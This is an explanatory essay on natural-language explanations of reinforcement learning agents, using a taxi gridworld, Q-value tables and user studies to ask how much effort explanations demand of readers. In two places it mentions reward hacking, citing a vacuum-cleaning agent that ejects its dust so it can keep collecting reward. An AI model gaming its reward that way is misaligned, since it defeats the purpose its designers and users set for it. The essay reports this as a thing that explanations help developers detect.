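# Natural-language explanations of reinforcement learning agents and the goal of minimal user effort

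## Reinforcement learning agents and the questions people ask about them

Explainable reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that deals with agents, which are programs that learn to act by trial and error. Engineers have built agents that play video games, drive simulated cars, steer robots and recommend drug treatments. Most recent agents store what they have learned in a neural network, and a person who inspects the network sees only numerical weights, not the reasons for the agent's actions.

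Researchers have responded with methods for explaining an agent's behaviour to people. In *xSRL*, a 2025 framework for explaining how safely an agent behaves, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues want explanations to be interpretable, "preferably in natural language, with minimal user effort". User effort is the time, attention and prior learning a person needs to get, read and check an explanation. The requirement assumes that ordinary sentences serve people better than pictures or formulas and that less work for the reader is better, and either assumption could be wrong on its own.

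### The basic terms, and a taxi

At each step, an agent observes a *state*, a description of the situation, and takes an *action*. The action changes the state and brings a *reward*, a number that may be negative. The *return* is the sum of the rewards up to the end of the task. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor that shrinks with delay, but the example below has no discounting. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, and a *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards.

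*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2008; first printed in a journal in 2000) gives a small example of this. A taxi drives on a five-by-five grid. Four of the squares are stops, labeled R, G, Y and B for red, green, yellow and blue. A passenger waits at one stop, and the taxi has to take the passenger to another. The state consists of the taxi's square, the passenger's location (one of the stops or inside the taxi) and the destination, which gives 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. The six actions are moving north, south, east or west, picking up the passenger and putting the passenger down. The reward is −1 for every step, +20 for delivery and −10 for trying to pick up or put down the passenger in the wrong place.

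The map below comes from the Farama Foundation's *Taxi*, a public implementation of the problem. A vertical bar is a wall and a colon is an open boundary.

```
+---------+
|R: | : :G|
| : | : : |
| : : : : |
| | : | : |
|Y| : |B: |
+---------+
```

If the taxi starts on the square directly above Y and the passenger is waiting at Y to go to R, the best route takes seven steps: move south, pick up the passenger, move north four times, and drop the passenger off. Its return is 20 − 7 = 13.

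That figure is also the *Q-value* of going south: the total future reward expected from taking a given action in a given state and then following the policy. In symbols, for policy π, state s and action a,

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = E\{\,r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \text{then follow } \pi\,\}$$

where E stands for the average over whatever chance there is in the environment (in the taxi's world there is none). The same number comes out one step at a time. South costs 1 and leaves the taxi at Y with six steps to go, a position worth 20 − 6 = 14, and −1 + 14 = 13. If the taxi goes north first, it has to come back, which adds two steps, so Q(north) = 20 − 9 = 11. Here is the full set, assuming that the taxi drives perfectly after its first action and that the fine of 10 replaces the ordinary step cost:

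| First action | What happens | Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| South | The taxi reaches the passenger; 7 steps in all | 13 |
| East or west | The taxi hits a wall and stays put; 8 steps in all | 12 |
| North | The taxi must come back; 9 steps in all | 11 |
| Pick up or put down | The taxi pays the fine, then needs 7 steps | 3 |

(The Farama version pays the 20 in place of the last step's cost, which makes the totals for south and north 14 and 12. The order stays the same.)

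An agent needs only this table to act well, because it takes the action with the highest number. The table does little to explain to a person why the taxi went south. The passenger would accept "it is coming to fetch you", but that reason can't be read from the values 13 and 11. Answering that south has the highest Q-value only repeats that the policy prefers south. Some of the ranking also looks wrong until one works out the arithmetic. Driving into a wall ranks above driving north because a blocked move wastes one step and a detour wastes two.

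The size of the gap between Q-values is also a poor guide to how clear the choice was. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, describe a user inspecting a similar taxi state, in which south scores barely higher than north or east. The margin is narrow because a wrong move is easy to undo and so lowers the score only slightly, not because the choice was doubtful. Yet researchers have put Q-values into sentences and offered them as reasons. One of the sample explanations in *Explainable robotic systems* (2020) is "I moved to the right because it has a Q-value of 0.744". Putting the Q-value into natural language does not fix its problems as an explanation.

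### Why a sequence of decisions is harder to explain

A program that labels photographs makes one decision per photograph, and an explanation can point to the part of the picture that mattered. An agent's network also turns an input into a single output, so researchers can apply many tools for explaining classifiers to agents with little change, as Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) point out in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. They also argue that the similarity is limited, using the example of a grid on which an agent must pick up a coloured key and open the lock of the same colour, while patches of ice carry a small chance of a large penalty. If the agent steps right, a good explanation might refer to the past (the agent already holds the blue key), the future (the blue lock is in that direction) or a trade-off between objectives (the short route crosses ice,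 and the agent's training favoured speed over safety). Tools that highlight features of the current input miss most of these reasons.

In the standard mathematical setting, however, the state contains everything the policy responds to, so "holds the blue key" is a fact about the present rather than the past. A person still needs an explanation of how such a fact connects to the action, which a list of input features does not provide.

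In the taxi's case, south and north both bring an immediate reward of −1 and differ only in how soon the reward of 20 arrives. The move south also looks like part of a plan. The destination R is north of the taxi, so going south takes it further from where the passenger wants to go and makes sense only as a first step in fetching and delivering the passenger. "Plan" is the observer's description, since a table of Q-values has no entry for "fetch the passenger, then deliver". The best action also varies with the state. On the same square with the passenger already aboard, it is north. The square belongs to 20 of the 500 states, since the passenger may be in any of five places and bound for any of four stops. South is the best action in only 5 of those 20, so someone who has watched once and concluded that the taxi always goes south from there is wrong about the other 15.

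*Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) distinguishes reactive explanations, which deal with the immediate moment, from proactive ones, which deal with longer-term consequences. An example of a proactive explanation is that if the car had not stopped, it would have run over a pedestrian.

There is some evidence that explaining an agent's immediate action doesn't help people identify its goal. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) showed users explanations of game-playing agents and asked which of four goals each agent pursued, such as eating dots or losing a life. Guessing would score about 25%. Users scored 28.7% with a method that describes the best next action, and 22.5% with SARFA, which highlights the parts of the state behind an action. They scored 53.0% with another method, so the task was possible. The study covers only one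 game and one kind of question, but its results support the argument that the next move alone is consistent with too many goals.

### Why, why not, when, and what next

Mishra and colleagues built their software, PolicyExplainer, around three questions that people ask an agent: why it takes an action, why it doesn't take a different one, and when it takes a particular action. A person who works alongside the agent will also want to know what it will do next.

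*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) argues that answers to "why action A?" often justify the action by showing that it contributes to the goal, but don't explain why the system preferred it to something else. For example, if a user asks why the taxi goes south, the answer "because that leads to delivering the passenger" is true, but it is equally true of north, which leads to the same delivery two steps later.

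A "why not?" question closes this gap because the user names the alternative. One answer compares outcomes, such as "Going north would have added two steps because the passenger is in the other direction." Another describes the smallest change to the state that would have changed the action, such as "If the passenger had already been aboard, the taxi would have gone north." Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning have so far run only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

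A "when?" question is about a pattern, and its answer can show whether an explanation of one state holds more widely. Mishra and colleagues describe a warehouse robot that can carry two boxes but drives past the second box with only one on board. An imagined user first asks why the robot moved on in that state instead of picking up the box. The answer is a pair of rules about box positions and spare capacity, from which he notices that the robot picks up boxes when it is carrying none. To find out whether this is true everywhere on the grid, he asks when the robot picks up boxes, and the answer confirms that it does so only when it is empty.

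"What will it do next?" differs from the other three questions because a person can check a prediction by watching what the agent does. Studies do not always use this check. The questionnaire in *CausalXRL* (2026) asks participants whether they feel they can anticipate the agents' next moves, which measures their confidence rather than the accuracy of their predictions.

### One action or the whole policy

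A question about one action in one state calls for a *local explanation*. A question about when the agent takes an action calls for a *global explanation*, or policy summary, which describes how the agent behaves across many states. Some explanations fall between the two. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) sorts more than 250 papers by what they explain and has a separate category for explanations of a particular sequence of steps, such as a single lost game. Saulières found only 13 works of that kind, which is surprisingly few given how much of the difficulty comes from sequences.

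Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some designers train a policy that is readable from the start, such as a set of rules, which the literature calls intrinsic explanation. Others use post-hoc explanation, leaving the trained policy as it is and explaining it afterward. A common post-hoc tool is the *surrogate model*, a simpler, readable model that a developer trains to imitate the policy. Saulières counts 54 works with built-in readable policies and 34 with surrogates, and half of the surrogates are decision trees.

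PolicyExplainer answers questions about a policy using a surrogate, a decision tree trained on a list of states and the action the policy takes in each. The tree tests features of the state, and each branch ends in a leaf that gives an action. To answer "why?", PolicyExplainer lists the tests that the current state passes on its way down the tree. To answer "why not north?", it finds the most similar state in which the policy does go north and shows the tests for both states. To answer "when?" for an action, it uses the three leaves with that action that cover the most states. The tree agreed with the policy at least 99% of the time in each of three test problems. It was allowed to overfit because its training data included every state it would have to explain.

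Decision trees are less effective at explaining agents in larger problems. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a tree that imitated an agent playing a Mario game. A deeper tree earned more reward, but its chains of tests were longer and harder to follow, and it still did not match the original agent. Even a tree that copies every action may test features that the network ignores. Its explanations would then not be faithful, meaning that they would not name the factors that actually produced the action.

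### Who is asking

Developers, domain experts and laypeople ask these questions for different purposes. According to Gajcin and Dusparic, developers want to check a system before release for reliance on accidental patterns and for reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way nobody intended (their example is a vacuum cleaner that ejects its dust so it can keep cleaning). A domain expert, such as a doctor using a treatment-planning agent, has to decide whether to follow a recommendation. Laypeople want reasons to trust the system, or want to know what they could change to get a different result. Gajcin and Dusparic judge that most existing methods serve developers and experts.

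An expert in the field where an agent is used may not be an expert in reinforcement learning. The HIV researchers who reviewed PolicyExplainer for Mishra and colleagues knew what a count of infected lymphocytes means, but none was an expert in reinforcement learning.

Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, measured how much audiences can differ in which explanations they find useful. They recruited 228 people online and kept the 183 who had not rushed. Participants saw a robot act, then read a randomly chosen explanation that cited either a Q-value or the probability of completing the task, and rated its usefulness from 0 to 10. The 84 who rated their own knowledge of machine learning at 2 or below out of 10 gave the Q-value explanations 1.94 on average and the probability explanations 7.56. The 22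 self-described experts gave them 7.33 and 8.36.

So the same sentence can be nearly worthless to one reader and quite acceptable to another. It is less clear that laypeople learned more from the probabilities. One of the methods that Cruz and colleagues used derives the probability from the Q-value itself, by the formula

$$\hat{P}_s = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10}\frac{Q(s,a)}{R^T} + 1$$

with the result held between 0 and 1, where R^T is the total reward for finishing the task. If that total is 1, a Q-value of 0.621 turns into 0.897, and 89.7% is exactly the chance of "reaching the table" that participants read in the scenario with that Q-value. The percentage carries the same information in a unit that people know, attached to a goal they can picture. That is a real gain in readability. But participants only rated the sentences, and nobody had to predict the robot's next move.

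Explanations for all these audiences come in a few formats. Sentences give a reason or a condition in ordinary language, such as "the taxi goes south because the passenger is waiting there". Pictures and video show the behaviour or its causes, such as clips of the agent at work or a heat map of the parts of a screen that most affected an action. Rules and logic describe the behaviour in exact notation, from if-then rules to temporal logic, whose formulas describe the order of events. One system can combine these formats. In *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025), a tool for exploring an agent's behaviour, the user picks conditions from menus, the software turns them into a temporal logic formula, and the answer comes back as video.

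## What makes an explanation interpretable, and how user effort is measured

Shefin and colleagues set five requirements for explaining agents whose mistakes could hurt someone. One is that explanations be interpretable with minimal user effort. Two others are a global explanation of the policy and local explanations of particular decisions. The fourth is fidelity, meaning that what an explanation predicts matches what the agent does. The fifth is to show how the agent's decisions change when an adversary interferes with it, so that developers can find the weak points.

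Broad coverage competes with the goal of minimal user effort, because an explanation that covers the whole policy, single decisions and behaviour under attack gives a person more to read than one that covers any of them alone. Shefin and colleagues do not define user effort, so it is hard to say how much is too much. Their user study scored participants' answers and confidence but did not measure the effort participants spent.

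In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested interpretability through three tasks: predicting a system's output from an explanation and an input, verifying a suggested output, and deciding whether a change to the input would change the output. By that standard, a full table of Q-values is interpretable to anyone who knows to pick the highest number in each row, even though it gives no reason for the agent's choice. User effort is the work a reader must do to complete such tasks, which is considerable for a table with 500 rows.

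### Where the effort goes

Some of the user's effort comes before reading an explanation. The user may have to learn a notation first. In *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022) interviewed a developer who had to explain how heat maps work every time they presented to end users. The user may also have to supply part of the explanation. CAPS, the earlier method that xSRL extends, describes groups of similar states in English, but the user has to provide the predicates for those descriptions. In the taxi example, somebody would have to write down conditions such as "the passenger is aboard" before CAPS could use them.

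Users spend effort reading an explanation and working out any pattern it leaves unstated. Moll and Dorsch (2025), in *A systematic review of human-centered explainability in reinforcement learning*, distinguish methods that produce an explicit explanation from those that provide visual or textual cues from which users must infer the agent's reasoning. Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, puts heat maps, selected trajectories, rules and decision trees among the methods that leave users to piece together a strategy from fragments. Including rules and decision trees is a harsher judgment, since a rule states its condition in full.

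In the taxi example, a one-sentence explanation can save the reader effort. On the square above Y, the best policy is to go south if the passenger is waiting at Y or is aboard and bound for Y, and otherwise to go north. Someone watching clips would have to see the taxi on that square with the passenger in several different places before guessing this rule.

But someone who reads the sentence, unlike someone who watched the clips, has not seen any of the policy in action. To check the sentence properly, they would have to look at what the taxi does in all 20 states that share the square. The reader no longer has to infer what the policy does but still has to check the sentence, a step that is easy to skip because the sentence already seems complete. Software can make checking easier. For example, Wu and colleagues' tool, LangXRL, lets users edit what an agent observed and see whether its action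 changes.

A method can also move effort from the reader to the designer. LangXRL produces sentences such as "I observed a pedestrian moving rightward, so I brake to avoid the pedestrian." To do this, a vision network finds the objects in the scene. The software hides an object, measures how far the agent's action probabilities shift, and traces the strongest influences back through earlier time steps. It then fills in a template. A developer has to obtain a vision network that recognises the right objects and write a template that suits the task.

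Building an explainer up front to save readers effort makes sense when many people will read many explanations of the same agent. It makes less sense for a developer who wants to debug one agent quickly and would have to build the explainer first. With CAPS, the person who writes the predicates may also read the explanations, in which case they have only done the work earlier.

### What the studies measure

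Researchers can measure whether an explanation worked and how much effort it took the user in several ways. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) separates objective measures, which record what people do, from self-reported ones, which record their opinions. The table lists the main measures of both kinds.

| What participants do | What the result shows | Main weakness |
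|---|---|---|
| Predict the agent's next action | Whether they can apply the explanation to one state | The answer may be easy to guess |
| Identify the agent, for example by its goal | Whether they grasp its behaviour over many steps | Researchers must train several agents |
| Find faulty decisions | Whether the explanation helps with debugging | Someone must decide which decisions are faulty |
| Answer while a timer runs | How long reading and reasoning take | Times are very noisy |
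| Rate their mental load | How hard the task felt | The rating mixes the explanation with the task |
| Rate their satisfaction or trust | Whether they like the explanation or the agent | They may have misunderstood it |

Researchers can easily test how well users predict an agent's next action, since they need only sample some states and record what the policy does. Gyevnar and Towers point out that the explanation can't mention the action without giving away the answer. They also doubt the measure's practical value, because agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, and nobody wants to review an explanation for each.

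The best-known questionnaire for mental load is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, a person rates its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers either average the six ratings or weight them by how relevant the person considers each one. The plain average is poorly suited to explanations. Someone who rates mental demand 80 and everything else 20 scores only 30, partly because reading a sentence takes no physical work. The questionnaire also covers only the task just completed, so it leaves out the time someone spent writing predicates.

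*ReShap* (2026) replaces an agent's policy with a readable one and evaluates it in a user study with two separate tasks. In one, participants work out by hand which action the readable policy would choose. In the other, they watch paired clips of the original and readable policies playing a game and rate how much they trust each agent's decisions. Separating the tasks is sensible, but trust ratings based on clips depend on how well the agent seems to play, and a person could give them without having understood any explanation.

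*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* shows that how well people say they understand an explanation can differ widely from how well they can use it to identify the agent's goal. Its 100 participants rated their understanding of each kind of explanation on a scale from 1 to 5. A description in words of the agent's next action averaged 3.50, and a video of the agent in a similar situation averaged 3.56. Yet participants identified the agent's goal nearly twice as often with the video. Their confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. With the description, they felt confident or very confident about 220 of their 400 answers, but only about 28% of those were right, barely better than guessing.

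Participants who were given the description took longer to answer correctly than incorrectly, a difference that did not show up in the ratings or in response times for the other three methods. The study's explanation is that those who answered correctly had used the time to imagine how the action might serve each goal. If so, fast answers were a bad sign, and it would have been wrong to treat them as proof of a good explanation.

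Most papers measure none of this. The same study cites a survey by Milani and colleagues, who found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning. Saulières found that 55 of 238 papers compare their explanations with another method's. Moll and Dorsch reviewed work from 2017 to 2025 and found that researchers rarely measure whether explanations improve people's decisions. Some newer work, such as *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026), judges explanations by a practical result.

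Saulières also describes an older scheme by Doshi-Velez and Kim that helps classify these studies. Researchers can test explanations with experts on a real task, with laypeople on a simpler task, or with a formula instead of people, such as the number of nodes in a decision tree. Using a formula takes the fewest resources, but researchers have to decide which one to use. Lage and colleagues observe that everyone would prefer a tree with 5 nodes to one with 5,000, but it isn't clear whether a designer should focus more on reducing the number of nodes or on shortening the paths through them.

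### Timing people as they read

Lage and colleagues ran their experiments to settle such choices. Their explanations were lists of if-then rules, written by hand to resemble the output of a learning system. The experiments used no reinforcement learning agents. The rules were about aliens, to keep participants from relying on what they already knew. The system recommended food in one version and medicine in the other. For example, a rule might be that if it is rainy and the alien is grumpy, the alien wants dairy or vegetables.

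Each version had three experiments. One varied the length of the explanation, using 2, 5 or 10 lines and 2 or 5 terms in each rule's output. Another introduced 1, 3 or 5 new concepts, which were combinations of conditions that the rules used repeatedly. Half of each participant's questions named each concept and defined it on a separate line, and the other half spelled the concepts out inside the rules. The last experiment varied how many lines mentioned the same condition, from 2 to 5. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and kept 367, dropping mainly those who failed the practice questions. They told participants to put accuracy first and speed second.

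The table gives the estimated change in response time, in seconds, among people who answered correctly.

| Change to the explanation | Medicine version | Food version |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more term in each rule's output | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more new concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Spelling concepts out instead of naming them | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of a condition | +1.9 | +0.9 |

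Going from 2 lines to 10 therefore added eight or nine seconds to a reader's time, while going from one new concept to five added about 24. The effect of new concepts was statistically significant in both the food and medicine versions, and the effect of repetition was significant in neither. Lage and colleagues write that the effect of length was significant only in the food version, but the p-values they print are far smaller for medicine.

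The fourth row is surprising because people normally shorten an explanation by naming an idea and then using the name, but here doing so slowed readers down. Lage and colleagues suggest that the separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. This matters for explanations of agents because many of them are built from predicates, which are named conditions. However, the aliens' concepts were new to everyone, whereas a reader already knows what "the passenger is aboard" means. The result is a reason to avoid invented vocabulary, but it doesn't show whether familiar terms would also slow readers down.

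In pilot work, Lage and colleagues also tried turning the rules into paragraphs, and the list seemed easier to follow. They report this as an impression, without figures, but it is a reason to doubt that prose always takes the least effort.

None of the changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. People took longer with harder explanations, as one would expect since they had been told to put accuracy first. Their ratings of difficulty mostly followed their response times, so in this experiment, unlike the one on agents' goals, ratings were a fair guide to effort. Lage and colleagues suggest that pay may explain the match, since workers earned more per hour when they finished faster and so may have preferred explanations that let them do so.

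The effort an explanation requires also depends on the task. In the experiment on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to judge whether a changed input would alter the result than to predict the output, and they made more mistakes. The same ten lines can therefore be quick to use for predicting what an agent will do, but slow for working out what it would have done if the passenger had been somewhere else.

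### What developers said they lacked

The experiment with aliens measures how long a person needs to find an answer that the explanation is assumed to contain. Developers who work with real agents often have a different problem. Before building LangXRL, Wu and colleagues interviewed 10 people who regularly used explanation tools in their work on recommender systems, games, a wind farm, autonomous driving and research. The interviewees wanted to detect abnormal decisions, understand the limits of their algorithms and help end users trust an agent to the right degree.

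Their complaints fell into four groups. Three of the ten said that their tools summarised behaviour without explaining it. One of them considered the explanation "Unit A attacks because it sees Unit B" useless. Two had tools that worked in some situations and failed in others. Three had tools that credited the agent with reasoning it probably hadn't done. In one case, the explanation for a car speeding up was that the next traffic light was about to turn green and might not stay green for long. The developer doubted that the policy could make such an inference and suspected that the road went downhill.

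Only the remaining two complained about effort, and both were thinking of their end users. One was the developer who kept having to explain heat maps. The other worried that users without the patience or background to follow an explanation would rely on it too much. For themselves, the interviewees mostly wanted explanations that were true and contained more information. Ten interviews are too few to show how common each complaint is, but they suggest that ease of reading was not these developers' main concern.

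Wu and colleagues tested LangXRL with 7 developers and 7 end users of the developers' models. In a simulated driving task, they secretly replaced 10 of the agents' decisions with bad ones. The developers found 87.1% of the planted decisions with LangXRL and 66.2% with an older method trained on explanations written by people. The developers also reported 33 other decisions as suspicious, and fellow practitioners agreed that 27 were abnormal.

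In another test, participants took over one of the cars themselves and drove among the agents. They reached their destination without a collision in 90.3% of episodes after using LangXRL and in 68.4% after using the older method. In a combat task from the game StarCraft II, teams of one participant and several agents won 65.2% and 51.5% of their games. (The paper's abstract gives improvements of 25.1% and 16.9% for the two tasks, which do not match these figures.)

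Both methods explain decisions in sentences, so natural language alone cannot account for the difference. It is also unclear whether the difference came from the content of the sentences or the way people saw them, because LangXRL came with replays, highlighted observations and the option to edit them, while the older method's explanations appeared as plain text. The study also had no group without explanations. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including such a group as a baseline, to check whether people's performance is close to random or biased in certain cases.

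### Who counts as a practitioner

Wu and colleagues use "practitioners" to mean people who build agents. Shefin and colleagues use it for people who must judge whether an agent is behaving correctly or needs someone to intervene, which describes an operator better than a programmer. The participants in Shefin and colleagues' study were second-year students from various subjects and people recruited online, not programmers or operators, and the researchers explained Q-values to them in everyday language.

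A developer has to trace a bad decision to something fixable. One of Wu's interviewees learned from an explanation that a car kept crashing at roundabouts because the agent treated them as intersections with missing traffic lights, and the team then designed a separate module for them. An operator may have only seconds to decide whether to take control, and needs to know whether the agent handles this kind of situation badly. A layperson has to decide whether to ride in the car at all, without being able to repair it and perhaps without being able to take over.

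Minimal effort can't mean the same amount of effort for every user. A developer may gladly spend an hour on one strange decision but won't read a page about each of a thousand ordinary ones. LangXRL lets users choose how much effort to spend. Someone in a hurry can press play and see explanations for only the important moments, while someone looking for a fault can stop at a single time step, open the list of the agent's observations and change them.

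## The case for explaining in natural language

Researchers who explain agents in sentences usually defend the choice in a line or two. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, write that such explanations help laypeople because they require no specialised knowledge, suit people's affinity for verbal communication and increase trust under uncertainty. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

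1. Many of the people who use agents know no machine learning.
2. People already explain behaviour to each other in words, by giving goals, reasons and contrasts.
3. One sentence can cover many states and leave out what does not matter.
4. Reading a sentence requires no new notation.

The conclusion is that language costs the user the least effort.

### Users who know no machine learning

Many users know no machine learning, which matters because laypeople in Cruz and colleagues' study gave Q-values low ratings. Mariotti, Alonso and Gatt (2020) argue in *Towards Harnessing Natural Language Generation to Explain Black-box Models* that natural language suits such users because people from many backgrounds can interpret it without studying mathematics or engineering.

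Plain English explanations avoid machine learning terms, but they may still use terms from the field the agent works in. An explanation of an agent that recommends HIV drugs may mention infected lymphocytes, a term that doctors know but patients may not. The premise that users don't know machine learning also gives no reason to prefer natural-language explanations for developers, who do.

### How people explain behaviour to each other

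*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications on how people explain things and concludes that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social.

Explanations are contrastive because people ask why one thing happened rather than another they had expected, which philosophers call the foil. The right answer depends on the foil. Suppose the taxi is on the square above Y and drives south to a passenger waiting at Y. It didn't go north because the passenger is at Y, and it didn't go east because there is a wall. Miller notes that people are good at working out the foil from language and tone, whereas software may have to prompt the user for it or guess.

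A contrast also makes the answer shorter. Miller cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that an explainer only has to name what differs between the two cases, not every cause of what happened. This fits Miller's finding that people rarely expect a complete cause and are content with a selection of one or two causes. A short sentence can therefore fully answer the question someone has, which is probably the best reason to expect sentences to take users little effort.

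Miller uses "social" to mean that an explanation is part of an interaction in which the explainer considers what the other person already believes. He adds that the explanation need not be in natural language. In his example, a user asks a program how it counted a spider's legs, and the program answers partly by highlighting them in the picture. His review therefore supports contrastive, selective and interactive explanations but does not favor a particular medium, and a picture can also be contrastive, for example by showing two routes side by side.

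Language has an advantage when the user wants to reply. In *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), an earlier version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues let people type follow-up questions, such as what the agent would do if part of the situation were different. Participants found this helpful when the agent's policy did not match their assumptions. ASQ-IT also lets users ask questions, but only those its menus allow.

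Miller also reports that people find statistical generalisations unsatisfying as explanations unless a cause comes with them. The high ratings that laypeople gave to percentages in Cruz and colleagues' study don't necessarily conflict with this, because those percentages were chances of reaching a goal, and participants compared them with Q-values rather than with causes.

### Whether an agent wants anything

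People readily explain deliberate behaviour with beliefs, desires and intentions. Miller describes a 1944 experiment in which the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around. Viewers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. A passenger will therefore easily accept "the taxi wants to pick you up". But the shapes had no intentions, so people's readiness to accept such a sentence is not evidence that it is true.

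The wording matters because people use it to distinguish intentional from unintentional behaviour. According to the psychologist Bertram Malle, whose work Miller reviews at length, people give reasons for intentional actions and only causes for unintentional ones. Giving a reason implies that the actor had desires and beliefs and acted on them. A table of Q-values contains no desires or beliefs, or at least none labelled as such.

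Heider proposed distinguishing intentional action from other events by whether the actor tries another way after meeting an obstacle. Miller repeats an example from the psychologist Tania Lombrozo. If a wall stood between Romeo and Juliet, Romeo would climb it or knock it down, but iron filings drawn to a magnet would stay behind the wall.

The taxi can behave like the filings. Suppose it is carrying a passenger from Y to R, and after its training has ended someone builds a wall between R and the square below. A driver who wanted to reach R would go around by moving east, north and west. The policy responds only to the state, which doesn't include the walls. So the taxi drives north, hits the wall, stays in the same state and drives north again, forever. (If it were still learning, each failed attempt would lower the Q-value of north until another action ranked higher.)

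On the original map, someone who believed that the taxi wanted to reach R would predict its moves well. Goal words like "wanted" are useful because they are short and often lead to good predictions. But they also suggest what the agent will do in situations it has never met, where it may behave quite differently.

An explanation also has to name the right goal, and the same action can fit more than one. Zhang and colleagues describe a simulated search-and-rescue task in which an engineer moves east through a grid of rooms. The engineer could be trying to clear rubble as soon as possible or to explore every room first, and these goals would lead to different next actions. An explanation would sound just as natural if it named the wrong goal.

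A writer can avoid some of these problems by describing effects, as in "the taxi goes south, which brings it to the passenger". A writer can also describe the designer's purpose. Miller cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that planets are not round for any purpose, while ball bearings are round because people designed them that way. Writing "its designers rewarded it for delivering passengers" gives a purpose without saying the taxi has desires. But an agent may not have learned what its designers intended, like the vacuum cleaner that ejects its dust so it can keep cleaning.

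### One sentence for many states

The taxi example shows how much one sentence can cover. The passenger is waiting at a stop in 400 of the 500 states. In 16 of those, the taxi is already on the passenger's square and only has to make the pickup. "It heads for the passenger" describes the best policy in the other 384. If the sentence continues "then picks up the passenger, drives to the destination and puts the passenger down", it covers all 500. For Admoni, the promise of language is that it can condense complex behaviour into the goals and actions people already think in.

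However, the sentence doesn't tell the reader which way the taxi will turn. In 48 of the 384 states, or one in eight, every best move takes the taxi further from the passenger because a wall is in the way. For example, if the passenger is at Y and the taxi is on the square just east of it, the taxi has to drive north twice, west once and south twice. Someone who had read that the taxi heads for the passenger would think it was malfunctioning.

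The sentence is still loosely true in these states, since the taxi is taking the shortest route. A trained policy may also contain real errors. If the policy had learned the wrong action in one state, a description of the correct behaviour would still fit the other 499, and an explainer aiming for brevity would probably omit the error. Someone checking whether the taxi is safe would care most about that state. Whether an exception matters therefore depends on the reader, and a writer who omits the exceptions makes that judgement for them.

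### What takes long to say

Most people can read a sentence without learning a notation, but some things take many words to describe. In the taxi's world, for example, one wall runs down two squares from the top edge, between the second and third columns. Two more run up two squares from the bottom edge, one between the first and second columns and the other between the third and fourth. This description is correct, but most readers would have to draw it before they could plan a route, while the map shows them the layout at once.

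Distances cause the same difficulty, since a reader has to trace "three squares north and two west" in their head. Simultaneous movement is also hard to describe. In the video game Pacman, several ghosts move at the same time as the player, but a writer has to describe them one after another, and the reader then has to put the movements back together. Sentences are better suited to conditions and reasons, such as "the passenger is aboard", than to shapes and positions.

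### The studies behind the claim

Three of the papers that Zhang and colleagues cite for the benefits of natural language come from outside reinforcement learning.

Alonso, Ramos-Soto and colleagues (2017), in *An Exploratory Study on the Benefits of using Natural Language*, studied a program that classifies leaves using fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true (a leaf may be somewhat long). They report that a web survey supported the idea that people understand the program's decisions more easily with a written interpretation of its reasoning. An expert wrote the interpretations by hand, and the researchers had built the classifiers with software designed to make them interpretable. The result is encouraging for careful explanations of rules that the writer can read. But a writer explaining a neural network's policy first has to find out what the rules are, and the policy makes a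 long series of decisions rather than one per leaf.

The paper by Mariotti and colleagues is a short overview with no new experiment. They support the claim that language suits people of diverse backgrounds by citing a paper in which Alonso and others call natural language "the preferred modality among humans", with visualization as a complement. They also mention a fracture-detection system whose written explanations medical readers found more trustworthy than visual ones. Neither is evidence that readers understood more. Mariotti and colleagues also relay a warning that relying heavily on human ratings could favour persuasive explanations over transparent ones.

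Gkatzia, Lemon and Rieser (2016), in *Natural Language Generation enhances human decision-making with uncertain information*, measured how well people made decisions using text. They had 442 adults play a game in which they used weather forecasts to decide where and when to send an ice-cream seller, and stated their confidence in each choice. The forecasts came as graphs, as text written by a program, or as both. The game decided at random whether it rained, using the forecast probabilities, and players won or lost money depending on the rain, their choices and their confidence.

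| Format | Average winnings | Average confidence | Average winnings, women only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs only | 81.15 | 78.5% | 60.83 |
| Text only | 101.33 | 66% | 113.86 |
| Graphs and text | 117.51 | 83.7% | 118.41 |

Players with text alone won about 25% more than players with graphs alone, although they were the least confident. Players with both formats won the most, but the difference between them and players with text alone was not statistically significant. Men won similar amounts with every format, so the improvement came largely from women. Because confidence affected winnings, some of the difference may reflect how boldly people bet rather than how well they understood the forecast. Caution can't be the whole explanation, since the players with both formats were also the most confident.

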